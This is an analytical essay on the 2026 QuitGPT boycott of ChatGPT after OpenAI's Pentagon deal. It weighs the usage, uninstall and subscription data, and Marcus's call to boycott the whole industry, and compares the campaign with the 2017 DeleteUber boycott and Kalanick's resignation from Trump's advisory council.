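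At the February meeting, Hegseth told Amodei that the Pentagon had many other vendors who had never raised Anthropic's concerns. OpenAI announced its own agreement within hours of Anthropic's deadline, but said its contract ruled out the same two uses. In April, Google reportedly let the Pentagon use its models for "any lawful government purpose," which is close to the wording Anthropic had rejected.

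In 2018, after thousands of its employees protested against a Pentagon contract to analyze drone footage, Google decided not to renew the contract and promised not to build AI for weapons. It withdrew that promise in February 2025.

No public figures show that Gemini, Google's chatbot, lost users over its Pentagon terms, but that is only weak evidence that people did not mind. Google occasionally publishes worldwide totals, which can rise even when many thousands of people leave. Google also builds Gemini into Android phones and its search engine, so someone who deletes the app in protest may keep using the model.

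Google's terms were awkward for QuitGPT because the campaign had recommended Gemini as an alternative to ChatGPT. The same page of its February website warned that larger companies were doing "much more to enable authoritarianism" than smaller ones, and Google is much larger than OpenAI. Google had also given $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund, the same amount as Sam Altman's gift, which QuitGPT counted against OpenAI. Recommending Gemini made some sense while the campaign was mostly about the Brockmans' $25 million, but it is hard to defend as advice to someone leaving over military contracts.

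Suppose a million people leave ChatGPT for Gemini because of the Pentagon deal. The military can still use both companies' models. Executives at OpenAI and elsewhere might conclude that OpenAI should have signed later and attracted less attention. A boycott gives companies a reason to behave better only if people switch to a company that behaves differently.

Claude met that test on surveillance and autonomous weapons, but not for people who oppose all military use of AI. A commenter on NickLaing's forum post pointed out that Anthropic had agreed in December to let the government use its systems for missile and cyber defense. The commenter thought much better of Anthropic after it refused the Pentagon's ultimatum. Amodei said the company had never objected to particular military operations.

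The argument about rivals is weaker if several companies set the same limits. Hegseth could dismiss Anthropic's two limits because he had other suppliers, and he would have had less choice if OpenAI, Google and xAI had all insisted on them. Customers of one company can do little to make its rivals adopt the same limits, but employees may have more influence. In March, employees of OpenAI and Google, which competed with Anthropic for the same work, filed a brief in the Washington case in their personal capacities. They supported Anthropic on whether the government could punish it.

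### Who should decide how the military uses AI

Another objection is that customers should not have this power even if they could get it. The elected government is accountable to voters for how it fights wars, while nobody elected Amodei, Altman, or the people who cancel subscriptions. Hegseth made this argument on February 27, when he wrote that the president and the American people would determine the future of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives."

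The America First Policy Institute, a policy group founded by former Trump officials, filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the Washington case. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, the institute said it had argued that decisions about the conduct of war belong to officials accountable to the president and the public. It added that a supplier able to withhold or alter important technology can endanger an operation without meaning to.

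The argument is strongest where a company wants a say during an operation. According to a Pentagon official's written testimony, Anthropic's leaders said at a December 2025 meeting that the military would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. Soldiers could die if a commander under attack had to wait for that call. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage policies, but requiring a phone call for an exception is a poor arrangement whatever its purpose.

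This argument is much weaker as a reason to punish a company for declining to sell something. Amodei agreed that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and he repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier. When a company refuses to provide a product for one purpose, the government is still free to get it elsewhere. If the government can ruin a company for refusing, it gains control over the company as well as the war. *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision* (Vincent, 2026) reported that seventeen former officials from both parties told the appeals court in October that its ruling would "threaten all defense contractors." Anthropic made a similar point in its request for a rehearing, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

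Foreign wars are the usual case for leaving decisions to elected leaders. Mass surveillance of Americans is a harder case, because a government that watches its own voters and critics can weaken the elections that are supposed to hold it accountable. "All lawful uses" is an adequate limit only if the law is adequate, and Amodei complained that the law had not caught up with AI. Congress could settle the matter by writing rules for both uses, which would be more democratic than leaving it to either Hegseth or Amodei.

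None of this gives customers a reason to keep paying. Cancelling ChatGPT gives them no control over the military, and the Pentagon can keep using OpenAI's models. The argument also leaves unanswered QuitGPT's first complaint, about money in elections, which has to matter to anyone who wants elected officials to decide.

### Marcus's call to boycott the whole industry

If moving from one chatbot to another changes little, one response is to stop using all of them. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of the AI industry, called for this on September 9. In *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI* (Marcus, 2026), he wrote that the leading AI companies were knowingly doing something dangerous and irreversible without the public's consent. He cited a post from that day by the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger, who put the chance that AI would kill all humans within a decade at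 more than 10 percent and wrote that there was not yet a plan for aligning superintelligence.

Marcus does not expect extinction, but he worries about smaller catastrophes, such as AI-designed pathogens, wars that AI-generated disinformation starts or escalates, and attacks on critical infrastructure. He thinks the danger comes from systems that are too unreliable to trust but have internet access anyway. He contrasted them with older kinds of AI, such as search and route-finding software, which follow fixed procedures and have never hacked a website on their own.

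He wants companies to pause building, or at least deploying, what he calls "incorrigible AI," meaning AI that people cannot trust or align with human values. He would end the boycott if the companies got "their house in order," and he does not want a permanent ban. He called a boycott a last resort. He would prefer government action but has lost faith in it. He had been hopeful when he testified in the Senate more than three years earlier, but nothing substantial had come to a vote since.

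An industry-wide boycott solves the problem of rivals, because people who leave ChatGPT do not go to Gemini. But it is harder to join than QuitGPT, which was easy mostly because people could switch to Claude and still get help with an email or a spreadsheet. Those who follow Marcus have to do without a chatbot. Stacker's *Is it actually possible to boycott AI in 2026?* (2026), an article from a marketing firm, pointed out that people can cancel ChatGPT but cannot avoid AI completely, since it runs inside their email, maps, banking and phones. Marcus does not object to some of that software, but ordinary users often cannot tell which parts are generative, so they may not manage to avoid them even if they try.

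It also treats companies alike when their conduct differs. A company that refuses the Pentagon loses its customers just as one that accepts does, so neither has a reason to behave better than the other. That may be fair on Marcus's terms, because he objects to the technology itself and Anthropic builds the same kind of model. But people who mainly care about surveillance or political donations would lose their only way to reward the company they think has behaved best.

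The demand is also harder to meet than a demand to stop donating. A company that paused its models to satisfy Marcus would lose business to competitors that did not, and he gave no test for when a model is reliable enough to release again. A boycott large enough to hurt every company at once might push them toward a joint pause, but the skeptics' objection that too few people join is much stronger when joining means giving up the whole technology.

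Marcus expected opponents to ask about China, whose companies could continue while American ones paused. He proposed a deal with China, which would remove much of the fear of falling behind, but customers cannot negotiate one. That would take the government Marcus had given up on, so his boycott would have to change its policy as well as the companies' conduct.

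## How many people left ChatGPT and whether they stayed away

Customers can put pressure on OpenAI only if enough of them leave. QuitGPT's organizers have published large participant counts since February, but those counts combine people who canceled a subscription with people who only promised to leave or shared a post.

### What the organizers counted

In February, TechRadar reported that about 17,000 people had pledged on the campaign's website to quit ChatGPT. That month the campaign claimed 700,000 participants on its site, according to Tom's Guide, which put sign-ups in the tens of thousands. According to a footnote on the site, QuitGPT counted anyone who had "shared on social media or joined on quitgpt.org," so most of the 700,000 had probably shared a post rather than signed up. People who joined could check several boxes, only one of which was for those who had canceled a subscription.

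The reported number of QuitGPT participants rose quickly after OpenAI's Pentagon deal. On March 2, Farrant put it at more than 1.5 million. Later that week, FOX 4's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* (2026) put it at 2.5 million, including people who had pledged to stop using the app.

| Date in 2026 | Participants claimed | Actions that counted |
|---|---|---|
| February | 700,000 | Sharing on social media or joining on the website |
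| March 2 | 1.5 million | Canceling, sharing or signing up |
| Early March | 2.5 million | Canceling, pledging to stop or sharing |
| May | 4.5 million | Joining "through social media and the petition" |
| June | 4 million | Website signatures, share counts and "credible app usage data" |

The organizers gave the May number in an interview in *Raving Against the Machine*, and Tom's Guide quoted the June number from the campaign's site. The June number is lower than the May number, so at least one of them is a loose estimate. If the June total includes people whose departure the organizers inferred from app data, it may also count people who had never heard of QuitGPT.

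None of these totals is a good measure of how many people left. Someone who signed the petition and shared two posts may be counted more than once, and people who had never used ChatGPT could take part by sharing.

### 1.5 million cancellations or 200,000

Some news outlets reported everyone who took part in the campaign as having left ChatGPT. GameRevolution's *ChatGPT Loses 1.5 Million Users Amid Pentagon Deal* used the 1.5 million figure that Farrant had given for all kinds of action combined. Psst.org interviewed the organizers, but still wrote in its introduction that the campaign had mobilized over four million people to cancel their subscriptions, about twenty times the number of cancellations the organizers claimed further down the same page.

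The claim in MediaPost that 1.5 million subscriptions were canceled may have the same origin. MediaPost also reported a total of 2.5 million participants. The 1.5 million figure matches the participant total from a few days earlier, so somebody may have mistaken that older total for a count of cancellations.

The claim is hard to believe in any case, because it implies that 60 percent of participants had been paying for ChatGPT. OpenAI had about 50 million consumer subscribers and 900 million weekly users in February, so fewer than 6 percent of its users were paying. People who join a campaign to cancel subscriptions are more likely than the average user to have one, but probably not ten times as likely, especially when the campaign also counts people who shared a post.

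The organizers' later estimate of 200,000 is more plausible. It is about 4 percent of the 4.5 million participants they claimed, close to the share of ordinary users who pay. They may have calculated it by applying that share to the participant total, since 5 percent of 4.5 million is 225,000. If so, the estimate is no more reliable than the participant total.

The two numbers could both be correct. The organizers said they had "directly caused" the 200,000, and other people may have canceled over the Pentagon deal without prompting from the campaign. But no published data supports the 1.5 million figure. The lower number equals 0.4 percent of OpenAI's consumer subscribers in February, and the higher number equals 3 percent.

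### What a 295 percent rise means

The most widely quoted evidence that people left comes from Sensor Tower, a company that estimates how many people download, use and delete apps. Lee (2026) reported in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* that US uninstalls of ChatGPT's app rose 295 percent from Friday, February 27, to Saturday, February 28. For every 100 people who deleted the app on Friday, about 395 deleted it on Saturday. Sensor Tower did not publish the number of people, so the percentage could describe a rise from 10,000 to 39,500 or from 100,000 to 395,000.

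Lee compared the 295 percent with an average "9% DoD uninstall rate" over the previous 30 days. The 9 percent is also a rate of change, the average of 30 day-over-day changes in the number of uninstalls. It does not mean that 9 percent of users normally delete the app each day. At that rate, ChatGPT would lose half its users in little more than a week.

Lee's average also doesn't mean that uninstalls had been growing by 9 percent a day, which would have multiplied them thirteenfold in a month. Percentage changes can average well above zero even when nothing is growing. If uninstalls go from 100 to 150 and back to 100, they rise 50 percent and then fall 33 percent, which averages to a rise of about 8 percent. Numbers that go up and down with the days of the week can easily produce an average like Lee's.

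A better comparison in the same report covers four days. From February 28 to March 3, average daily uninstalls were 200 percent higher than in the previous 30 days, or three times the usual level. That is a large and sudden reaction, but it is smaller than the 295 percent figure and far below the "almost 600%" that QuitGPT's organizers claimed in May without giving a source.

Uninstalls are an imperfect measure of how many people left ChatGPT, because deleting the app does not cancel a subscription or stop someone from using ChatGPT in a browser.

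### Why daily users fell so much less

The number of people using ChatGPT each day changed much less than the number deleting it. US daily active users fell 13 percent on Saturday and another 5 percent on Sunday, to about 17 percent below Friday. Most of that drop was probably an ordinary weekend dip, since many people use ChatGPT for work or school and don't use it on weekends. Compared with the week before, US daily users were down only 2 percent.

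Visits to ChatGPT's website in the United States appeared to fall more, to 17 percent below the previous week. However, Lee dated the earlier figure February 23, a Monday. If the comparison was between a Sunday and a Monday, the weekend would explain much of that drop too. Lee used the same date when comparing daily users, so even the 2 percent drop may overstate the loss.

Claude's growth that weekend was much easier to see. Its US downloads rose 37 percent on Friday and 51 percent on Saturday, doubling in two days. On March 2, it had more US downloads than ChatGPT for the first time. Its US daily users grew by about 27 percent from Thursday to Sunday.

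But Sensor Tower estimated that ChatGPT's mobile audience was still 60 times as large as Claude's. If Claude had doubled its audience entirely with people who quit ChatGPT, ChatGPT would have lost less than 2 percent of its own. This is how Claude could reach the top of the App Store in a week when ChatGPT's usage barely changed.

App Store reviews exaggerated the effect even more. One-star reviews of ChatGPT rose 775 percent on Saturday and exceeded 5,000 a day by Monday. They show that people were angry, but writing a review takes a minute, and reviewers can keep using the app.

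### March and April

Sensor Tower's later figures suggest that the wave of uninstalls lasted for weeks and then mostly subsided. According to Futurism, uninstalls were 413 percent higher in March than in March 2025, and 132 percent higher in April than a year earlier.

| Period | Compared with | Rise in uninstalls | Multiple of the earlier level |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 28 | February 27 | 295% | 3.95 |
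| February 28–March 3, daily average | Previous 30 days | 200% | 3.0 |
| March 2026 | March 2025 | 413% | 5.1 |
| April 2026 | April 2025 | 132% | 2.3 |

The last two rows are not comparable with the first two because ChatGPT grew from about 400 million weekly users in February 2025 to 900 million a year later. That growth alone would have more than doubled uninstalls, even if each person was no more likely to delete the app. Uninstalls in March were far above that level, but in April they were barely above it. These worldwide user totals may not match growth in any one country, but the boycott's effect on uninstalls seems to have been small by April.

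A return to normal uninstalls means only that few others were following the people who left in March, not that those people came back. The number of people still using ChatGPT is a better measure of whether it recovered.

*Gen AI Chatbots* (2026), by Apptopia, another company that estimates app use, compared seven chatbot apps by their daily users. ChatGPT's share was 38.7 percent in March, down from almost 52 percent six months earlier, and had fallen for four months in a row. Claude's share rose from about 4 percent in February to 10 percent. The number of daily ChatGPT users also fell, although downloads of the app rose by 8 percent.

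Alberto Romero put ChatGPT's share of US daily users at 42 percent in February. If his figure is comparable with Apptopia's, ChatGPT lost a little over three points of share while the market grew by 5 percent, so it had roughly 3 percent fewer daily users than the month before. This is consistent with Sensor Tower's figure of 2 percent for the first weekend.

Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that, by Sensor Tower's measure, ChatGPT's share was 46.4 percent by the end of May, compared with 27.7 percent for Gemini and 10.3 percent for Claude. The American Bazaar, summarizing the same report, wrote that ChatGPT had held 50 percent until January. ChatGPT therefore lost about four points in four months and showed no sign of regaining them, but its share did not collapse.

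The two companies agree on the direction of these changes but not on the levels. Sensor Tower's report gave Claude 245 million monthly users, while estimates of its consumer users in March had ranged from 18 million to 30 million. Some of these figures must be counts of very different things, so they are safer to use for trends than for total users.

### What card payments and receipts show

Payment data can show whether people started or stopped paying, which app data cannot. Indagari, which analyzes card transactions, studied about 28 million US consumers. It found that Claude's paying customers and revenue grew by roughly 75 percent between January and mid-May, according to The Next Web's *Claude is winning over paying consumers in a market ChatGPT has owned* (2026). Growth continued after the March spike in sign-ups, so not everyone who paid for Claude that month was making a brief gesture.

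Indagari's figures are good evidence that Claude's gains lasted, but only indirect evidence about ChatGPT. PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Sees Surge in Subscriptions* noted that the data does not cover every consumer and leaves out free users and Claude's business customers. The figures also do not show how many new subscribers canceled ChatGPT for Claude, since some may have kept paying for ChatGPT or never paid for it.

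In *ChatGPT Subscribers Paying for Claude Had Lower Retention*, YipitData, a research firm that tracks purchases through emailed receipts, followed Americans who were paying for ChatGPT on December 31, 2025. Of the 40,857 who did not also pay for Claude at the start, 80.4 percent were still active on June 30, compared with 72.5 percent of the 2,439 who paid for both.

About a quarter of the people who had paid for both services kept only Claude, while 5 percent kept only ChatGPT. Nearly all the rest still had both, and fewer than 3 percent had neither. People who already know a rival have less to learn when they switch. MediaPost's columnist, for example, had used the free version of Claude before canceling ChatGPT and signing up for the paid version of Claude.

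The panel does not show that people left because of politics. People who were paying for two chatbots in December may have been programmers or other heavy users with particular reasons to prefer Claude. YipitData warned that its results show an association, not that Claude caused people to leave. It also did not publish the same figures for the six months before. If 80 percent is the normal rate, the boycott had no visible effect on this group, but if the normal rate is 85 percent, OpenAI did worse than usual.

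The method also overstates ChatGPT's retention. YipitData counted anyone who subscribed directly through OpenAI as active for up to 400 days unless it saw a cancellation, and it may have missed some cancellations. Someone who canceled in March but got no email about it could still count as a subscriber in June.

Even so, the panel shows that the organizers' estimate is small compared with ordinary turnover. About 20 percent of the ChatGPT subscribers in the panel had left by June. If the same share of OpenAI's 50 million consumer subscribers left, that would be 10 million people in six months, or about 55,000 a day. At that rate, the 200,000 cancellations that QuitGPT claimed would equal less than four days of turnover. American subscribers may not be typical of subscribers worldwide, but turnover would have to be many times lower for 200,000 cancellations to stand out.

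### ChatGPT's size in the fall

By the fall, ChatGPT had more users than before the boycott. In late July, Hess (2026), in *OpenAI's ChatGPT about to reach 1B weekly users*, reported from internal company data that ChatGPT had close to one billion weekly users, a target OpenAI had meant to reach by the end of 2025. Sina's *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (2026), a Chinese news report, said OpenAI announced more than 1.2 billion at its developer day in late September. OpenAI reported about the same number in early December, a third more than in February.

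OpenAI also said in December that ChatGPT had passed 100 million paid plans. Some headlines described this as double the 50 million it had reported in February, but the February number covered only consumers, while the new one included businesses (Kowalski, 2026, *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paid Plans*). In February OpenAI had also claimed more than nine million paying business users, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*. Adding those gives about 59 million, so a fairer estimate of the growth is roughly 70 percent. OpenAI has not said how the 100 million divides between individuals and businesses (Faisal, 2026, *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide*).

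A cheaper plan may account for much of that growth. Futurism reported in the spring that OpenAI hoped to attract 112 million people to its $8-a-month ChatGPT Go plan by the end of the year. OpenAI expected the number of people on the $20 Plus plan to drop by about 80 percent, to nine million. The total includes subscribers to both plans, so someone who moved from Plus to Go did not appear as a loss.

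These totals show that the boycott did not stop ChatGPT from growing, but they don't measure how many people left and stayed away, because new users replace those who leave. A million people could have quit for good in March and the total would still have been about 1.2 billion.

### What else was driving people away

ChatGPT was losing market share long before QuitGPT existed. *ChatGPT's market share is slipping as Google and rivals close the gap* (Nolan, 2026) gives Apptopia's figures for the year before the boycott.

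| App | Share in January 2025 | Share in January 2026 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 69.1% | 45.3% | −23.8 |
| Gemini | 14.7% | 25.2% | +10.5 |
| Grok | 1.6% | 15.2% | +13.6 |

Gemini and Grok together gained almost exactly what ChatGPT lost, and Grok gained more than Gemini. QuitGPT told people to avoid Musk's Grok, so objections to Trump's donors can hardly explain this shift. Google had released a stronger model and a popular image generator, and Altman had declared a "code red" at OpenAI in December. One in five chatbot users had more than one app by then, so ChatGPT could lose share when its users spent some days on a rival, even if they kept the app.

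The decline may have sped up once the boycott began. From September to January ChatGPT's share fell by less than two points a month, if Apptopia's various figures are comparable. In February and March it fell by more than three points a month. But other events in the same weeks could also have hurt ChatGPT. OpenAI started showing advertisements and retired GPT-4o, an older model with many devoted users. Anthropic ran Super Bowl commercials that mocked ChatGPT's advertisements.

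Anthropic was also releasing products that people wanted to pay for. EMARKETER's *Claude's paid subscriber surge reveals competitive shift in consumer AI* credited some of the growth in subscriptions to Claude Cowork, the programming tool Claude Code, and a feature that lets Claude operate a computer. In Indagari's data, the number of new subscribers rose fastest from late January through February, and a record number of former subscribers returned in February. OpenAI's announcement of its Pentagon deal, which set off the uninstalls, came at the end of that period, too late to explain most of these subscribers. Politics may still have attracted some of them, because Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was already in the news.

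Claude's climb in the App Store also began before Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms. It rose from 124th in the United States on January 28 to somewhere in the twenties by February 22, according to Sensor Tower. However, climbing the last twenty or so places usually takes many more downloads than climbing the first hundred.

### The campaign or the Pentagon deal

The Pentagon deal almost certainly caused most of the jump in uninstalls on February 28. The jump came within a day of OpenAI's announcement, too suddenly for competition from rival products to explain it. QuitGPT's contribution is much less clear.

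The campaign had already been running for more than three weeks and had reached a large audience on Instagram. Lee reported no spike in the 30-day baseline, which covers nearly all of that time. A modest increase might not show up in a monthly average, but if the Brockmans' donations had driven away as many people as the Pentagon deal did, Sensor Tower would probably have noticed.

QuitGPT recommended both Gemini and Claude, so someone leaving over the donations could have picked either. In March, Claude's share of daily users more than doubled, while Gemini's stayed at about 25 percent. This is more consistent with people wanting to reward Anthropic for its refusal than with people only wanting to stop paying OpenAI. By this measure, the buycott of Anthropic was larger than the boycott over donations.

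QuitGPT may still have increased the reaction to the deal. Its organizers told Psst.org that they had been "successful in publicizing" it, and they already had a website, a large following and a list of alternatives when the news broke. Without the campaign, some people who were angry about the deal might have done nothing. But newspapers, celebrities and Anthropic's own executives were also publicizing the deal, so the campaign's part in the uninstalls could be anywhere from very small to substantial.

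### What data would isolate the boycott's effect

OpenAI could answer much of this from its own records. Daily cancellations for each plan, starting at least a year before the boycott, would show how many more people canceled in February and March than usual. Cancellations in the weeks before February 27 would show the effect of the donations campaign separately from that of the Pentagon deal. Following the canceled accounts until the fall would show how many people had resubscribed and how many had kept using the free version.

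Outside researchers could partly measure how many people left and whether they stayed away by using card or receipt data, much as Liaukonytė and colleagues used households' purchase records to study the Goya boycott. They would track people who paid for ChatGPT in January to see who stopped paying, when, and whether they began paying for a rival. Comparing the results with the same measurements for early 2025 would help separate a protest from normal turnover.

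Comparing cancellations in Democratic and Republican counties could help show why people left. QuitGPT's February demand named Trump and Republicans, so a boycott over donations should have raised cancellations much more in Democratic counties, while Claude's new programming tools should have appealed to people in both. If cancellations rose about equally everywhere, the donations were probably not the main reason. A much larger rise in Democratic counties would suggest a political motive, but it would not show whether people were responding to QuitGPT or to the Pentagon deal, which also angered many Democrats. To separate the two, researchers would need to know who had seen the campaign's posts and compare their cancellations with those of similar people who had seen only the news.

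## Whether DeleteUber made Uber leave Trump's advisory council

Outsiders have better data on the 2017 boycott of Uber than on QuitGPT. New York City publishes records of individual rides, card payments show spending across the country, and Uber later told investors that customers had left. Five days after the hashtag #DeleteUber appeared, Uber's chief executive, Travis Kalanick, gave up his seat on President Trump's advisory council.

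### From the travel ban to the resignation

The council, the Strategic and Policy Forum, was a group of business executives who were to meet Trump regularly to discuss jobs and the economy. Kalanick's membership had drawn protest before the boycott. *Anti-Trump Protesters Blockade Uber Headquarters* (Bukhari, 2017) reports that protesters blocked Uber's San Francisco headquarters on January 20, the day of Trump's inauguration. Kalanick stayed on the council after that protest.

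On Friday, January 27, Trump signed an order barring refugees and travelers from seven majority-Muslim countries. Protesters gathered at airports the next day, and the New York Taxi Workers Alliance, a union with many immigrant members, asked taxi drivers to stop serving John F. Kennedy International Airport (JFK) from 6 to 7 p.m. The same day, Kalanick said the order could affect thousands of Uber drivers and promised to support them financially. But he defended staying on the council, writing on Facebook that "by speaking up and engaging we can make a difference."

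At 7:36 p.m., Uber's New York account tweeted that it had turned off surge pricing at JFK and that riders might wait longer. Surge pricing raises fares when there are too few drivers to meet demand. Many people took the tweet as an attempt to break the taxi drivers' strike. According to *This Is the Guy Who Started the #DeleteUber Protest* (Farber, 2017), Twitter user Dan O'Sullivan started #DeleteUber, and it was the top trend in the country by the end of the night.

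Uber's main rival, Lyft, condemned the ban and pledged $1 million to the American Civil Liberties Union, which was fighting it in court. On Sunday, Americans downloaded Lyft's iPhone app more often than Uber's for the first time, Fortune (2017) reported. On Wednesday, *Uber Is Making It Easier to Delete the App* (Rahim, 2017) reported that so many people wanted to close their Uber accounts that the company had to automate the process. Uber set up a $3 million legal fund for drivers and others affected by the ban. It also emailed people who had left to say that it shared their concerns, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Uber CEO quits Trump's business advisory group*.

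The council was due to hold its first meeting on Friday, February 3, and Kalanick had planned to go. On Thursday he told Trump and then Uber's staff that he was leaving the council.

DeleteUber had no organizers who could set terms, and O'Sullivan's stated aim was broader than the council. He wanted to warn any company that hoped to "quietly make money" at Trump's side that it would face consequences. But many boycotters objected to Kalanick's seat on the council. The racial justice group Color of Change had also written to every member of Trump's business councils asking them to resign, according to *Trump Council CEOs Had Been Pressured to Step Down For Months* (Zarya, 2017). Kalanick's resignation was a concession because he did what that letter asked.

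### Whether Uber tried to profit from the stoppage

Critics accused Uber of profiting from the strike and undermining it. In Cornell University's *Uber shuns civil society with bumbled response to strike* (2017), Dania Rajendra, who taught at the university's Worker Institute, called the company's conduct a "transparent attempt to profit".

The tweet is poor evidence of profiteering, because Uber earns less from a ride when it turns off surge pricing. Uber said it wanted to avoid profiting from the protest, and it had previously promised to limit surge pricing during disasters after people accused it of exploiting emergencies. At least some protesters were using Uber to reach JFK that evening because of restrictions on the airport train. If Uber had charged them double, people would probably have boycotted it for that instead.

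The charge of strikebreaking is more plausible, since cheap rides give people less reason to support a taxi strike. Uber replied that it had sent the tweet 36 minutes after the stoppage ended. Errata Security (2017), a blog that defended the company, argued that higher fares draw extra drivers to an airport, so without them Uber would carry no more passengers than on a normal day. Neither answer addresses the complaint, reported in Business Insider's *Furious customers are deleting the Uber app*, that Uber had kept picking up passengers during the stoppage. Uber said its drivers were free to stop working whenever they wanted.

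In a 2018 update to Schneider (2015), *Analyzing 1.1 Billion NYC Taxi and Uber Trips, with a Vengeance*, the software developer Todd Schneider examined the city's trip records and found that neither the stoppage nor the change in Uber's prices appeared to have much effect on the number of pickups at JFK that evening.

So the boycott began at least partly with a misunderstanding. Techdirt's *The Massive Overreaction To Uber's Response To JFK Protests* (2017) made that case within two days, but noted that many people already disliked Uber and that Kalanick's seat on the council made matters worse. Uber apologized for the confusion over the weekend, but people kept deleting their accounts. Kalanick could still address one of their complaints by leaving the council.

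### How many riders left

The reported number of deleted accounts grew over time. When Kalanick left the council, news outlets, including Engadget in *Uber CEO Travis Kalanick leaves Trump's advisory council (updated)* (2017), were citing a New York Times figure of more than 200,000. The Drive's *Uber’s U.S. Business Is Recovering After Scandals, Report Says* later gave more than 400,000. Schneider quoted a Times report that about half a million people had asked to delete their accounts that week.

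In the prospectus for its 2019 stock market listing, Uber wrote that because of the campaign "hundreds of thousands of consumers stopped using the Uber platform within days." This is more useful than the number of deleted accounts, since some people who deleted theirs may have rarely used the app. Uber could have been sued over false statements in the prospectus, so it had good reason not to invent the claim. But it also had a reason to describe risks fully, and it did not say how many of those people came back.

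The loss was a small share of Uber's customers. Second Measure, a firm that analyzes card payments, estimated that about 10 percent of US consumers used Uber in September 2017. If that means about 25 million adults, the 200,000 to 500,000 people who left would be 1 to 2 percent of them. QuitGPT's organizers claimed to have directly caused cancellations equal to 0.4 percent of OpenAI's consumer subscribers. Uber also lost revenue from every active rider who left, whereas most people who leave ChatGPT were not paying for it.

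Second Measure found that Uber's US sales "took a nosedive" in January and February and were back to their earlier level by March. The boycott cannot explain much of January's drop, because only three days of the month remained after the night the hashtag appeared. February is also about 10 percent shorter than January or March, which would lower monthly sales even if no customers had left. The boycott probably reduced sales in February, but by less than the drop in the monthly figures.

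Weekly market share is a better measure because a short month or a quiet winter affects both Uber and Lyft. Low (2017), reposting an article from the technology site Recode, reported that Uber's largest drop in US market share since the start of 2014 came in the week of January 30. Schneider found that in New York, Uber had its largest weekly loss of share since mid-2015 and Lyft had its largest gain. Two weeks after the stoppage, however, Uber had its largest weekly gain of 2017.

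That rebound came soon after Kalanick's resignation, so some boycotters may have returned because they had gotten what they wanted. Schneider pointed out that Uber might also have offered discounts, and that Lyft's earlier gain might have come from its own promotions.

Some riders did not return to Uber. In the Brooklyn neighborhoods of Gowanus, Greenpoint and Prospect Heights, Lyft's share of rides rose from about 15 to 30 percent in the week after the stoppage and stayed there for the rest of the year. Across the city, Lyft gained more in neighborhoods that had voted heavily for Hillary Clinton, which suggests that politics was one reason people switched that week. But the relationship was weak, and it almost disappeared when Schneider compared all of 2017 with 2016, so politics does not explain much of Lyft's growth over the year.

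### The scandals that followed

Most of Uber's troubles in 2017 came after Kalanick left the council. On February 19 a former engineer, Susan Fowler, published a blog post about sexual harassment at the company. Within weeks Waymo, Google's self-driving car spinoff, sued Uber over trade secrets, a video showed Kalanick berating a driver, and reporters revealed that Uber had used software to evade regulators. Kalanick resigned as chief executive in June.

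The later scandals can't explain a resignation from the council on February 2, but they make Lyft's subsequent gains much harder to interpret. In Second Measure's data, about 13 percent of ride-hailing customers used only Lyft in December 2016, nearly 17 percent by March and 19 percent by September. Two-thirds of that increase had happened by March, but by then people had read about Fowler as well as the council. Only the first three weeks of the boycott preceded the scandals.

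Uber's share of US sales fell by about three points a year from the start of 2014, from 91 percent to 83 percent in September 2016. It then fell faster, to 73 percent by September 2017. Uber attributed its 2017 losses in the United States and Canada to "adverse publicity events," without saying how much each had contributed. Lyft was also spending heavily to expand.

Estimates of Lyft's gains varied widely as well. PYMNTS reported in 2018 that Lyft, using emailed receipts, put its national share at 35 percent, up from 20 percent a year and a half earlier. Second Measure's card data showed 27 percent that March, and Certify, which processes business travelers' expenses, put it at 19 percent for the first quarter. Lyft had an interest in the highest figure, but all three may be accurate counts of different groups of riders.

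### Customers, employees and drivers

The Los Angeles Times' *Uber CEO Travis Kalanick quits Trump's advisory council* (2017) printed Kalanick's February 2 message to staff in full. The message did not mention the boycott or customers. Kalanick wrote that people had misinterpreted his membership as an endorsement of Trump, which had created a "perception-reality gap" about the company, and that staying "was going to get in the way" of arguing for immigrants. He thanked employees for their questions and stories on Tuesday and mentioned what he had heard from drivers.

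The message seems to support the view that employees and drivers persuaded him to leave. DW's *Uber CEO quits Trump team* (2017) also attributed the resignation to "a barrage of criticism from his own staff." But a chief executive writing to employees will naturally talk about them, and he had little to gain from admitting that a boycott forced him off the council. His worry about what people thought of Uber fits the theory that companies concede to protect their reputations, but those people included customers.

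The timing is better evidence than the message. Kalanick defended his seat on Saturday and gave it up on Thursday, so whatever changed his mind probably happened or became much stronger in between.

| Source of pressure | Up to Saturday, January 28 | From Saturday night to Thursday, February 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | No large wave of departures | More than 200,000 deleted accounts |
| Employees | Known disagreement, including an email from Uber's technology chief rejecting Trump | Tuesday's questions and a 25-page document called "Letters to Travis" |
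| Drivers | Thousands possibly affected by the travel ban | Personal appeals to Kalanick and reports of lost business |
| Protesters | A blockade of headquarters | Continuing protests |

Employees had already objected before the boycott. In his Saturday post, Kalanick acknowledged that "many people internally and externally" might disagree with him, but he stayed on the council. Employee pressure grew during the week. Some of their anger may have come from the boycott, since they were now working for a company that many people were publicly denouncing.

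According to a New York Post headline listed in Aaron's *Today's Headlines* (2017), drivers said #DeleteUber had caused a sharp drop in business. If some of them told Kalanick this, the loss of customers influenced him through the drivers he thanked.

Pressure from customers and pressure from employees are therefore compatible explanations. Without the boycott, Kalanick would still have faced an unhappy staff and a difficult meeting on Friday, much as other executives on the council did. He might have waited a few more days to see whether the deletions slowed if his staff had not been angry. The boycott very likely affected when he left the council and may well have determined whether he left at all, but nobody outside Uber can say how much of the decision was due to customers alone.

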